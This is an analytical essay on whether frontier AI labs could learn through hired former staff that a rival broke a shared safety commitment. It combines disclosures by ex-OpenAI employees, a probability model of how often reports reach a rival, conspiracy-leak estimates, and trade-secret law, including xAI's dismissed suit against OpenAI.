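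Compliance facts should in one respect spread more easily than technical knowledge, because a mover can describe a missing test in a sentence, while engineers may need to work together for months to pass on a training technique. Movers who stay friends with former colleagues could also tell them how the new employer runs its tests. Knowledge seems to have flowed back in this way among 154 semiconductor firms between 1980 and 1995, where a firm that lost an inventor became more likely to cite the firm that had hired them.

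### What former AI lab staff have disclosed

The best-documented disclosure concerns OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI made this promise alone, but it was more specific than many commitments shared between labs.

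Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, explained his resignation on X on 17 May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been short of computing power, but he gave no figures. Four days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to 20 per cent. They said OpenAI's leaders had routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets.

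Most of the six said that the shortage had grown worse after the board tried and failed to remove Altman in November 2023, but one said it had been there from the start. One also said that nobody had ever defined how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise, although it had just disbanded the team that was supposed to use the chips. A rival that hired only one of the six would have heard only one of these accounts.

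Leike had joined Anthropic in a similar role by 29 May, according to Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024). He may have told his new colleagues more than he told the public, but they could already have read about the shortfall in *Fortune*. An estimate of its size came out only in April 2026, when the *New Yorker* put the team's share of computing power at about 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, as Tech Brew reported.

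Another disclosure more closely resembles Lab B's skipped test. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team that April, told the *New York Times* that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its search engine Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, but later acknowledged to the newspaper that a small trial had used an early version of the model.

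Rosie Campbell, another former OpenAI employee, gave more detail in court in May 2026, testifying that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). The deployment dated from 2022, so news of it took well over a year to reach the press and more than three years to reach a courtroom.

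Elon Musk, who controls the rival lab xAI, heard Campbell's evidence through a lawsuit rather than by hiring her. He was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission, and his lawyers called her as a witness (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, was working for its competitor Anthropic by April 2025, when he and 11 other former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that, in a three-page declaration, Markov said Altman had lied to staff about his part in the company's exit agreements and called OpenAI's charter a "smoke screen". The judge refused to accept the brief. These statements challenged OpenAI's sincerity about its safety principles but did not identify a particular test or safeguard that was missing.

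Dario Amodei's case suggests how long a rival can know such things before the public does. OpenAI's charter said that if another developer came close to building safe artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. Amodei worked on safety at OpenAI and made this clause his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he found out that Microsoft had gained a veto over any merger with such a developer, according to Tech Brew.

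The clause was a promise to rivals, and once Amodei had left and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, the head of one of those rivals knew of a reason to doubt it. In an interview about why he had left, *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (Fortune, 2023), he spoke of a group who believed in safety and trusted one another. He did not mention the veto. The *New Yorker* reported his account of it in 2026, from more than 200 pages of notes. Amodei founded his lab rather than joining one, and the veto weakened a promise without necessarily breaking it. Still, his case shows that a rival can have this kind of information for five years without outsiders noticing.

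### Why there is no known case of a rival finding out

There is no documented case of a frontier lab learning from a new hire that a rival had broken a shared commitment. The facts above came out through public posts, journalists and a court. New hires may seldom reveal breaches, or they may reveal them without anyone outside hearing about it.

Labs have good reason to keep quiet about what recruits tell them. Repeating it would invite a lawsuit from the old employer, and might expose the recruit to one as well. A lab could instead act on the information without explaining why, for example by dropping a planned delay to its next model. The recruit may also have mentioned a missing safety test in passing, to a colleague who took it for gossip. None of this would leave a public record. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that movers say nothing, but it also means nobody can point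 to an example of the check working.

Movers' public statements don't settle the question. Clive Chan, the second person hired for OpenAI's hardware team, joined Anthropic in June 2026. When people on X asked him about OpenAI's chip, he said he could disclose nothing beyond what the company had announced, according to 凤凰网's *突发！OpenAI芯片元老加入Anthropic* (2026). He referred them to a blog post that OpenAI had published with its partner Broadcom the previous October. He was protecting know-how, and his answer doesn't show whether he would have kept quiet about a breach of a safety commitment. Nor does it show what he told his new colleagues in private, although he presumably knew that OpenAI would be watching for leaks.

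Other former staff have spoken publicly, but in general terms. Jacob Coxon worked on model training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and criticised both when he quit in September 2026. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

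Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of what Coxon had written. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. One lab could not use serious warnings like these to work out whether another had kept a promise.

Movers' statements can also conflict. When John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic three months after Leike, he said publicly that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for safety research, and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to it. He and Leike had worked at OpenAI at the same time. Anthropic could ask both of them for details, while outsiders had only two short posts to compare.

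### Why movers speak or keep quiet

Some former staff have risked large sums of money for reasons of conscience. William Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team, told TIME in 2024 that the interview might cost him shares worth millions of dollars, but he thought public discussion of the labs was more important. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, although he believed this meant giving up millions. OpenAI later said that it would not take back shares from former employees who criticised it.

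But both men spoke to the public. Someone who thinks a breach endangers everybody may see little point in telling only a competitor, which cannot stop it and might respond by speeding up.

Loyalty to old colleagues often discourages disclosure, because a mover who reports a skipped test may be exposing a friend who approved the schedule. Disclosure may also harm safety work. After current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public, Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that safety work depends on people keeping one another's confidences. He has a point, since engineers who expect a leak may stop putting their doubts in writing. But loyalty to colleagues can also be a reason to speak. Goldman (2024) reported that Leike ended his posts with an appeal to OpenAI's staff to change the company's culture.

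Many movers still hold shares in the company they left, which gives them a financial interest in it. Markov told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose money if Musk won. Sutskever, who had left to found a rival start-up, estimated his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

Shares probably discourage public statements more than private ones. Suppose a mover still holds $2 million of Lab B's shares and expects news of the breach to cut their value by 5 per cent. Posting about it would cost the mover $100,000. Telling a manager at Lab A would cost nothing unless the story got out. The mover probably also has shares in Lab A, which might rise if Lab B's reputation suffered. Others therefore have reason to doubt the mover's account, because the mover could profit from giving it.

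People who want to keep working in the industry also have to think about their next employer. A manager at Lab A may be glad to hear about Lab B's failings, but may then wonder what the same person will say about Lab A in two years. In a field this small, a reputation for indiscretion could last. Chan avoided that risk by praising OpenAI's chip team as he left, saying he doubted there was a better one anywhere, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic poaches OpenAI's second-ever chip engineer as both companies race toward IPOs*.

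People with a grievance are more willing to talk but harder to believe. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for OpenAI's directors of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to RTÉ. He had worked with Altman for years, but he had also tried to remove him and failed. When Musk sued OpenAI, the company questioned his motives, saying he was trying to damage a competitor of xAI, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. The jury sided with OpenAI. A lab accused by a former employee would almost certainly question the accuser's motives too, whether or not the accusation was true.

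The effect of these motives depends on where people go next. People who leave the industry don't have to impress another lab and can speak as freely as their shares and contracts allow, but those who join a rival have a new job to protect, which gives them more reason to criticize only in private.

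## How likely is a breach to reach a rival this way, and how soon?

A simple formula shows how the odds depend on the number of witnesses. The inputs below are illustrative assumptions, because nobody has measured how often movers report breaches.

Let *n* be the number of witnesses at Lab B, *h* the chance that any one of them joins Lab A in a given year, and *d* the chance that a witness who joins says something usable. Lab A can then expect *n* × *h* × *d* reports a year. If the witnesses act independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one report within *t* years is about

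1 − exp(−*n* × *h* × *d* × *t*)

where exp(−*x*) is the chance that something expected *x* times doesn't happen at all.

Suppose *h* is 3 per cent and *d* is 20 per cent. The 3 per cent is close to the yearly rate that the figures above imply for moves from DeepMind to Anthropic. The 20 per cent is a guess. Six of the 200 people who know about the skipped test would join Lab A in a year and make 1.2 reports between them on average. Lab A would have a 26 per cent chance of hearing that the test was skipped within three months and a 70 per cent chance within a year.

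For the hidden training run, which had ten witnesses, the chances are about 1.5 per cent and 6 per cent. Lab A would have to wait seven months for an even chance of hearing about the skipped test, and more than 11 years for the same chance of hearing about the run.

| Joins Lab A in a year (*h*) | Says something usable (*d*) | 200 witnesses, three months | 200 witnesses, one year | 10 witnesses, one year |
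|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20% | 26% | 70% | 6% |
| 1.5% | 20% | 14% | 45% | 3% |
| 5% | 20% | 39% | 86% | 10% |
| 3% | 2% | 3% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 3% | 50% | 53% | 95% | 14% |

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one has the same effect as doubling any other, but some are much less certain than others. The available figures suggest that *h* is between 1.5 and 5 per cent for a pair of labs like DeepMind and Anthropic. There are no comparable figures for *d*, which could be 2 per cent if most movers keep quiet or 50 per cent if they talk freely. Across that range, the chance of hearing about the skipped test within a year runs from 11 to 95 per cent. Lab B has some control over another input, the number of witnesses.

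### What a report is worth

Lab A may also hear about breaches that never happened. A recruit might misremember a date, or not know that another team ran the test. Suppose Lab A initially sees a 10 per cent chance that Lab B skipped the test. Over three months, Lab A has a 26 per cent chance of hearing a report if Lab B did skip the test, and a 5 per cent chance if it did not.

Of 1,000 labs in Lab B's position, 100 would have skipped the test, and 26 of those would be reported for it. The other 900 would have kept their promise, but 45 would be falsely reported. Only 26 of the 71 reports would be true. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, a single report therefore raises the probability of a breach from 10 to about 37 per cent.

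One report cuts Lab A's confidence that Lab B has kept its promise from 90 to 63 per cent. Lab B has probably still kept it, but Lab A could end its own restraint because its confidence is now below the 75 per cent needed in the earlier example.

A second independent report would raise the probability of a breach to about 75 per cent. The odds start at 1 to 9, and each report multiplies them by 26/5, or 5.2, so two reports bring them to 3 to 1. Three months without a report have much less effect, lowering the probability only from 10 to 8 per cent, because 74 of the 929 labs with no report skipped the test. A year without a report would lower it to about 4 per cent.

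These results depend heavily on how often false reports occur. A single report would raise the probability of a breach to 74 per cent if the chance of a false report were 1 per cent instead of 5, but to only 16 per cent if that chance were 15 per cent.

False reports are a bigger problem when detecting the hidden run, because true reports of it are so rare. If Lab A had a 5 per cent chance of hearing a false report of a hidden run in any three months, and a 1.5 per cent chance of hearing a true one when a run existed, almost every report it heard would be false. Hearing one would raise the probability of a run from 10 to about 12 per cent.

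### Why two teammates are not two sources

Two people from the same team may repeat the same mistake. If their manager wrongly told them both that the test had not happened, Lab A would hear two matching accounts of a breach that never happened. Suppose that once one teammate has reported a breach, the other has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing if the breach happened and a 60 per cent chance if it did not. The second report then raises the probability of a breach from 37 per cent to only about 44 per cent, instead of 75.

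Labs often hire people who already work together. When OpenAI's Zurich team moved to Meta, any story they had all heard at the office would have counted as only one source, even if each of them repeated it. Recruits who don't know each other may also have heard the same rumour, since AI is a fairly tight-knit industry (Beri and Baker, 2026, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*).

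*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes 28 methods governments could use to check a ban on some kinds of AI research. One is to have several employees from different divisions, perhaps five or more, sign statements that no banned work is under way. Accounts from different divisions would be more independent, so Lab A would learn more from a tester and a data-centre engineer than from two testers.

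Lab A is also less likely to hear of a breach if its recruits move in groups. If the six recruits came as two teams of three, and the members of each team either all talked or all kept quiet, the chance of a report within a year would fall from 70 to 33 per cent.

### Who leaves, who knows and who is listening

People who know about a breach may be more likely to leave than their colleagues, because it troubles them or because they complained and lost their jobs. If witnesses to the skipped test were twice as likely to join Lab A, the lab's chance of hearing about it within a year would rise from 70 to 91 per cent. If they were half as likely, because many had helped to arrange the breach, the chance would fall to 45 per cent.

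Whistleblowing cases suggest that many of the people most willing to talk do so before they leave. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 77 per cent of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing while they still worked for the organisation, and at least 67 per cent first reported it within a year of discovering it. Half first reported it to someone inside the organisation.

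If AI staff behave the same way, some breaches will come out before any witness changes jobs, and the witnesses who move without having spoken up may be the more discreet ones. But the sample includes only people who succeeded and became well known, so it is weak evidence about those who never spoke up.

A lab can also choose who knows about a breach. If Lab B confined the hidden run to ten loyal people with valuable unvested shares, *h* might fall to 1 per cent and *d* to 5 per cent. Lab A's chance of hearing about the run within a year would then be 0.5 per cent instead of 6 per cent. Lab B could also divide the work so that few of those involved understood its purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists this as a difficulty for any whistleblowing system, since employees need enough information to report signs of a violation.

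Waiting longer doesn't fully make up for having few witnesses, because some witnesses will leave Lab B for somewhere other than Lab A. If a quarter of Lab B's leavers join Lab A and a fifth of those say something usable, each witness has a 5 per cent chance of ever reporting to Lab A, counting only their first move. With ten witnesses, the chance that Lab A ever hears about the breach is about 40 per cent.

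Some prohibited work may need even fewer people. Scher cites an estimate that developers came up with about half the innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Testing such ideas at full scale takes far more computing power, which makes the work easier to notice. Scher also expects AI systems to take over much of the research that people do now, and an AI agent cannot resign and join a competitor. If automation cut the number of people who knew about the hidden run from ten to three, Lab A's chance of hearing about it within a year would be under 2 per cent.

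A breach is more likely to reach at least one of several rivals than to reach Lab A in particular. If 7 per cent of Lab B's staff moved to one of three major rivals each year, a rate inferred from DeepMind's figures, the chance that at least one rival heard about the skipped test would be 50 per cent within three months and 94 per cent within a year. For the hidden run, the chances would be about 3 and 13 per cent. Lab A benefits, however, only if it hears of the breach itself or another rival tells it.

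Notice periods and garden leave delay such news. If movers had to wait six months between jobs, Lab A could hear nothing from them in the first six months, and its chance of hearing about the skipped test within a year would fall from 70 to 45 per cent. Even a one-month wait would cut its chance of hearing within three months from 26 to 18 per cent.

### News that comes after the next model

Labs now release models so quickly that news of a skipped test will often arrive too late to affect the model concerned. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April. It started a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers on 3 September, according to *GPT 6*, a web page that tracks the model. The gaps averaged about two months.

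In two months, Lab A would have an 18 per cent chance of hearing about the skipped test and a 1 per cent chance of hearing about the hidden run. If Lab B had kept to OpenAI's release dates and skipped the test on its March model, Lab A would not have had a 50 per cent chance of hearing about it until early October, when Lab B would already have released three newer models. Anthropic took about five months to go from Claude Mythos 5 to Claude Mythos 5.2, though it released other models in between. A gap that long would give Lab A a 39 per cent chance of hearing about the skipped test in time.

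A late report is more useful if the breach is repeated. If a lab skips the same test on every model, witnesses have more time to leave, and a report about the March model is also evidence about the September one. Most of the wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's sample was ongoing, and where they knew the end date, it had lasted a median of three years. Over three years, Lab A would have a 97 per cent chance of hearing about a practice with 200 witnesses, but only a 16 per cent chance with ten.

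Early signs of a breach can be more useful than firm proof that comes later. *Timely exposure of a secret project* (Hermans, Hamers and colleagues, 2018) uses a nuclear weapons programme to show how weighing time against ease of detection can reduce the harm from a secret project. A recruit who knows only that Lab B has reserved an unusual number of chips has weaker evidence than one who worked on the hidden run. But if Lab A learns about the chips before the pause begins, it can ask questions before giving up three months of training.

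### How long other secrets have lasted

The physicist David Robert Grimes developed a similar formula to test whether large conspiracies could stay secret. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), he let *N* be the number of people who know a secret and *p* the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that all of them keep it for a year is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of a leak that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Treating this as the yearly rate of leaks, he put the chance of exposure within *t* years at

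*L* = 1 − exp(−*t* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ])

Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out.

| Scandal | People counted as knowing | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | about 4 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | about 4 in a million |
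| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | about 245 in a million |

He used the lowest rate, to give the conspirators the best possible odds. Even so, he found that the chance of exposure stayed below 5 per cent for five years only if no more than about 2,500 people knew the secret. The limit was about 1,250 people for ten years and 125 for a century. He concluded that secrets last mainly because few people know them, rather than because those people are unusually discreet.

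In the running example, each witness has a 0.6 per cent chance per year of making a usable report to Lab A. That is about 24 times Grimes's highest leak rate and nearly 1,500 times his lowest. At his highest rate, the skipped test would have a 5 per cent chance of coming out within a year, and at his lowest, less than 0.1 per cent. Some gap makes sense, because making a private remark to a new colleague is much easier than exposing a government programme, but the size of this one is a reason to suspect that 20 per cent is too high for *d*.

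Grimes's rates are also very uncertain. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objected that the three secrets behind them all came out, and nobody can count the secrets that never did. Leaving those out probably makes the estimated rate too high, as Grimes acknowledged. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, noted that the 30,000 people counted for PRISM were the agency's entire staff, when hundreds or even tens may have known. Counting whole workforces makes the estimated rate too low.

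The estimated leak rate depends heavily on the head count. Only 28 FBI agents worked on the hair analysis at the centre of the forensic scandal. If Grimes had counted them instead of 500 staff, his method would have given a leak rate of about 0.44 per cent a year, close to the 0.6 per cent in the running example. A count of 28 is probably too small, since the scandal involved other forensic work, but the size of the change shows that the three cases can't settle much about the rate.

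Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these secrets were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for instance, revealed misconduct at the FBI laboratory that he had taken no part in. The objection matters less for staff moves, because a witness only needs to know about a breach. But Whitehurst's case shows that people can ignore a report. He wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over about five years before the scandal became public.

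The formula also had a mathematical error. In a reader's comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that when the number of people who knew a secret shrank, Grimes's curves showed a drop in the chance that it had already been exposed, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction* by adding up the risk over time. His main results did not change, because they assumed a constant number of people.

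The formula is also flawed for very large groups. Because the yearly chance of a leak cannot exceed 1, the formula never allows for more than one expected leak a year, so a secret takes at least three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure, however many people know it. Grimes originally calculated that a cover-up by drug companies with 714,000 staff would take 3.17 years to reach that level. When he reused essentially the same leak rate with weekly steps in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), he got only 45 weeks for companies with about a quarter more staff. The choice of time step makes almost no difference with 200 witnesses or ten.

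A leak is harder to count on when only a small group knows the secret. Ross concluded in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments like Grimes's cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. Hagen added that many secrets need to last only until the plan has worked. The hidden training run fits both descriptions, since it requires ten people to keep quiet for three months.

### Which breaches such odds could deter

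A manager who cares only about the company's interests will break a promise if the gain is greater than the expected loss, which is the chance that a rival finds out times the loss if it does. With a 70 per cent chance of discovery, a loss about one and a half times the gain is enough to deter the breach. With a 6 per cent chance, the loss has to be about 17 times the gain. Both figures assume that the rival believes and acts on every report. If it acted on only half of them, the losses would have to be about twice as large.

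Skipping a test might save Lab B a week or two, but Lab B could easily lose more than that if Lab A found out and abandoned its own restraint. The risk of exposure through staff moves might therefore deter a routine breach that many people know about, especially one that Lab B would have to repeat with every model. It would do little to deter the hidden run, which could give Lab B three months' lead and would probably stay secret until the pause was over. It also wouldn't deter a security lapse that Lab B expects to fix within days.

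A misleading safety report is an intermediate case. If 30 people knew that the report left out a bad result, Lab A would have a 16 per cent chance of hearing about it within a year and a 30 per cent chance within two. That might be enough to worry the executive who approves the report, because outsiders may still be relying on it when Lab A finds out.

Deterrence also depends on managers thinking about the risk. At least 67 per cent of Beri and Baker's cases involved organisations that had already been the subject of whistleblowing, and at least 53 per cent involved organisations that faced it again later. Most of these organisations were very large, so repeated cases are not surprising, but earlier exposure had not stopped the wrongdoing.

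A manager who worries about leaks may tell fewer people. If Lab B gave the untested model to a small group, so that 50 people knew about the breach instead of 200, Lab A's chance of hearing within a year would fall from 70 to 26 per cent. Lab B would still have skipped the test, and fewer of its own staff could object.

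## What does trade-secret law let a new hire say and a rival lab hear?

A former Lab B engineer who tells Lab A about the skipped test could breach the confidentiality agreement they signed with Lab B, which binds only them. They could also violate trade-secret law, which applies even to people who signed nothing, so Lab B could sue Lab A as well. If Lab A's lawyers think that risk is high, they may tell new staff not to discuss their old employer at all, and very few witnesses would then say anything usable.

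### How the Defend Trade Secrets Act works

Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act in 2016 so that companies could sue over stolen secrets in federal court. Until then, they had mostly relied on state law. The Act's definitions are in section 1839 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. A lab that sues has to show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it.

Almost any business, scientific, technical or engineering information can be a trade secret, including methods, procedures and code. It doesn't have to be recorded, so an engineer who takes no files can still carry trade secrets in their head. But the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have "independent economic value" because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

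A person can misappropriate a trade secret by acquiring, disclosing or using it, depending in each case on what they knew. Acquiring a secret is unlawful if the person knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. These include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, and breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one. Working the secret out independently or taking a rival's product apart to see how it works is not improper.

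It is unlawful for a person to disclose or use a secret without the owner's consent if they obtained it by improper means, or if they knew or had reason to know that it came from someone who owed the owner a duty of secrecy. Nearly every engineer at a frontier lab owes such a duty. Lab A could therefore be liable for using a secret even if a recruit volunteered it.

Lab A can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs, because it can be liable if it had reason to know that the recruit was wrongly disclosing a trade secret. It is safer if it had no reason for suspicion, but if Lab B's lawyers write to say what the recruit disclosed, Lab A will find it much harder to plead ignorance about anything it does with the information afterwards.

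A court can order the losing company to pay for the owner's losses and to give up the unjust gains it made. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount, so an award of $5 million could become $15 million. The owner must sue within three years of when it discovered, or should have discovered, the misappropriation. The Act also covers conduct abroad if the offender is American or if part of the wrongful act took place in the United States, so it could apply to a DeepMind researcher who moves from London to a lab in San Francisco.

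California's parallel law, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, defines misappropriation in nearly the same words. One difference is that the state act requires the defendant to show that the information was easy to find out, instead of requiring the owner to prove that it was hard. The state act also displaces other state-law claims that depend on the same alleged theft, as OpenAI argued in its *Notice of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), but not claims for breach of contract.

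### Can a broken promise be a trade secret?

Lab B could easily show that it kept its testing schedule confidential, but it would have more trouble showing that the bare fact of a skipped test has independent economic value.

Lab B's best argument for trade-secret protection is that knowing what failed can be worth as much as knowing what worked. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafted the model for most state trade-secret acts, wrote in its commentary that information can be valuable "from a negative viewpoint", giving the example of long and expensive research that proves a process will not work. Suppose Lab B spent six months finding out that its biology test couldn't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, so it skipped the test. A recruit who explained this could save Lab A the same six months.

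A recruit who says only that Lab B skipped the test teaches Lab A nothing about how to build or test a model. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about whether the government could disclose pesticide companies' data, the US Supreme Court said in a footnote that a trade secret's value lies in the competitive advantage it gives its owner. If disclosure reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the owner loses money because customers value the product less, not because it has lost that advantage. Similarly, if Lab A stops trusting Lab B after hearing about the skipped test, Lab B has lost its reputation for keeping promises rather than a technical lead. The footnote is only a guide, because the case concerned the constitutional protection of property and came 32 years before the Act.

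The same reasoning favours Lab B in the case of the hidden training run. If Lab A hears about the run, it can resume its own training and end Lab B's three-month lead, which is the kind of advantage the court had in mind. Trade-secret law may therefore make it easier to keep the serious breach secret than the lesser one.

Lab B could try a similar argument about the skipped test, since Lab A might save a week or two by dropping its own test in response. That argument seems weaker, because Lab A already knew how to skip a test and only needed a reason to do so.

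A judge might also be reluctant to help a company hide misconduct. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), an influential summary of the law, suggests that people may sometimes have a right to disclose a secret that bears on public health or safety, or on a crime. But a new hire who tells only a rival lab would struggle to claim they were informing the public, and breaking a voluntary safety commitment is usually not a crime.

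Labs that want to protect general facts about their work may have to explain specifically why those facts are valuable. In December 2025, xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal court refused to block the law while the case continued. The judge found that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it hard to conclude that the company was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

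By July, that case had reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That month, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) announced a brief in favour of greater transparency. The March ruling doesn't settle whether such a summary can be a trade secret, and no court appears to have decided whether a broken safety commitment can be one.

### Eight departures from xAI

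The most relevant case so far is xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI, which concerned know-how rather than safety. Eight engineers and executives left xAI in the summer of 2025, nearly all of them for OpenAI. In September, xAI sued OpenAI under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, accusing it of arranging the departures to get xAI's secrets.

The accusations against the eight varied widely. xAI alleged that Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok models, uploaded the company's entire source code to a personal cloud account. It accused another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code and other confidential files to his own device. Two more employees admitted keeping work chats on their devices and later sharing them with an unidentified third party, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). One tried and failed to open an xAI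 document about data centres after starting at OpenAI. The complaint showed only that two others had changed jobs.

OpenAI replied that xAI had described what other people did and had never alleged that OpenAI received or used any of the material. xAI had emphasized a cloud-storage link that an OpenAI recruiter sent to Li the day before he allegedly uploaded the code. OpenAI said that the link led to paperwork about pay and benefits, and that xAI itself said Li had uploaded the code to his own account. OpenAI also noted that, according to xAI, Fraiture had deleted the files while on garden leave, before he started his new job.

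Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 but let xAI amend its complaint. She accepted that xAI might have a case against a couple of its former employees. Two former employees had used an encrypted app to talk to the same OpenAI recruiter around the time they took files. But Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". If a company were liable for what its recruits did before they arrived, even when it never used what they took, it would take a legal risk whenever it hired someone who had improperly kept files.

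xAI asked for six months to gather evidence from other litigation before trying again. Lin refused, saying that it should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The amended complaint that xAI filed in March concentrated on a presentation that Li had allegedly given to OpenAI engineers during his job interviews, while he still worked at xAI. OpenAI had earlier denied that the presentation took place, but a judge who rules on a motion to dismiss has to assume that the facts alleged are true.

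### What OpenAI had to know

Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June 2026, this time without permission to amend. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* gives her reasons, three of which matter for what one lab can hear about another.

The first concerns what an interviewer may ask. xAI argued that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets by asking him to present a past project, knowing he worked on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns from rewards. Lin called questions about previous work a routine part of hiring. She found nothing to suggest that OpenAI had asked for xAI's proprietary methods, or that Li would have had to give away secrets to discuss the subject. If such a question were enough, she wrote, employers could be liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past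 work".

Lin also held that OpenAI was liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that it was hearing a trade secret. xAI said that Li's slides covered its training recipes, the methods that had worked best and the problems it had run into. It also said that the first slide was marked "confidential material" and that an xAI engineer had confirmed that the slides contained trade secrets. But xAI had not filed the slides with its complaint, and Lin couldn't tell how detailed they were or how much of that detail Li had passed on.

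The label on the slides didn't help xAI either. Lin pointed out that Li might have used the slides only as notes and never shown the label or read it aloud. Interviewers who did notice it could have thought it referred to Li's promise to OpenAI to keep the recruitment confidential. Even if they understood that the material was confidential to xAI, they might have thought it was merely sensitive. xAI had offered no facts to rule out any of these innocent explanations.

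Lin contrasted this with *Genentech v. JHL Biotech* (2019), in which the biotechnology company Genentech had accused a competitor of receiving one of its technical reports. The report's cover had Genentech's name and the words "Confidential" and "Internal Only" on it, and someone had told the recipient not to show the report to others. xAI had not alleged that the label on Li's slides included xAI's name, or that Li had asked his interviewers not to share the contents.

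Finally, Lin held that OpenAI would not have been liable for merely listening, even if it had known that Li was revealing secrets. xAI had not alleged that OpenAI used the secrets or disclosed them further, so acquisition was the only remaining basis for liability. In her view, a company acquires a secret only by actively doing something to get it. She relied partly on *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), in which a California appeals court interpreted the same wording in the state act. That court noted that the legislature had written "acquire" instead of "receive", and concluded that a company that comes to possess a secret inadvertently has not acquired it.

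This protects a lab that hears a secret and leaves it alone, but not one that builds the secret into its next model, because using a secret is a separate form of misappropriation. It also doesn't clearly protect a lab that questions every recruit about a rival's technology, since questioning is an active step. In a July 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, Apple alleges that an OpenAI executive told Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes to their interviews (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*).

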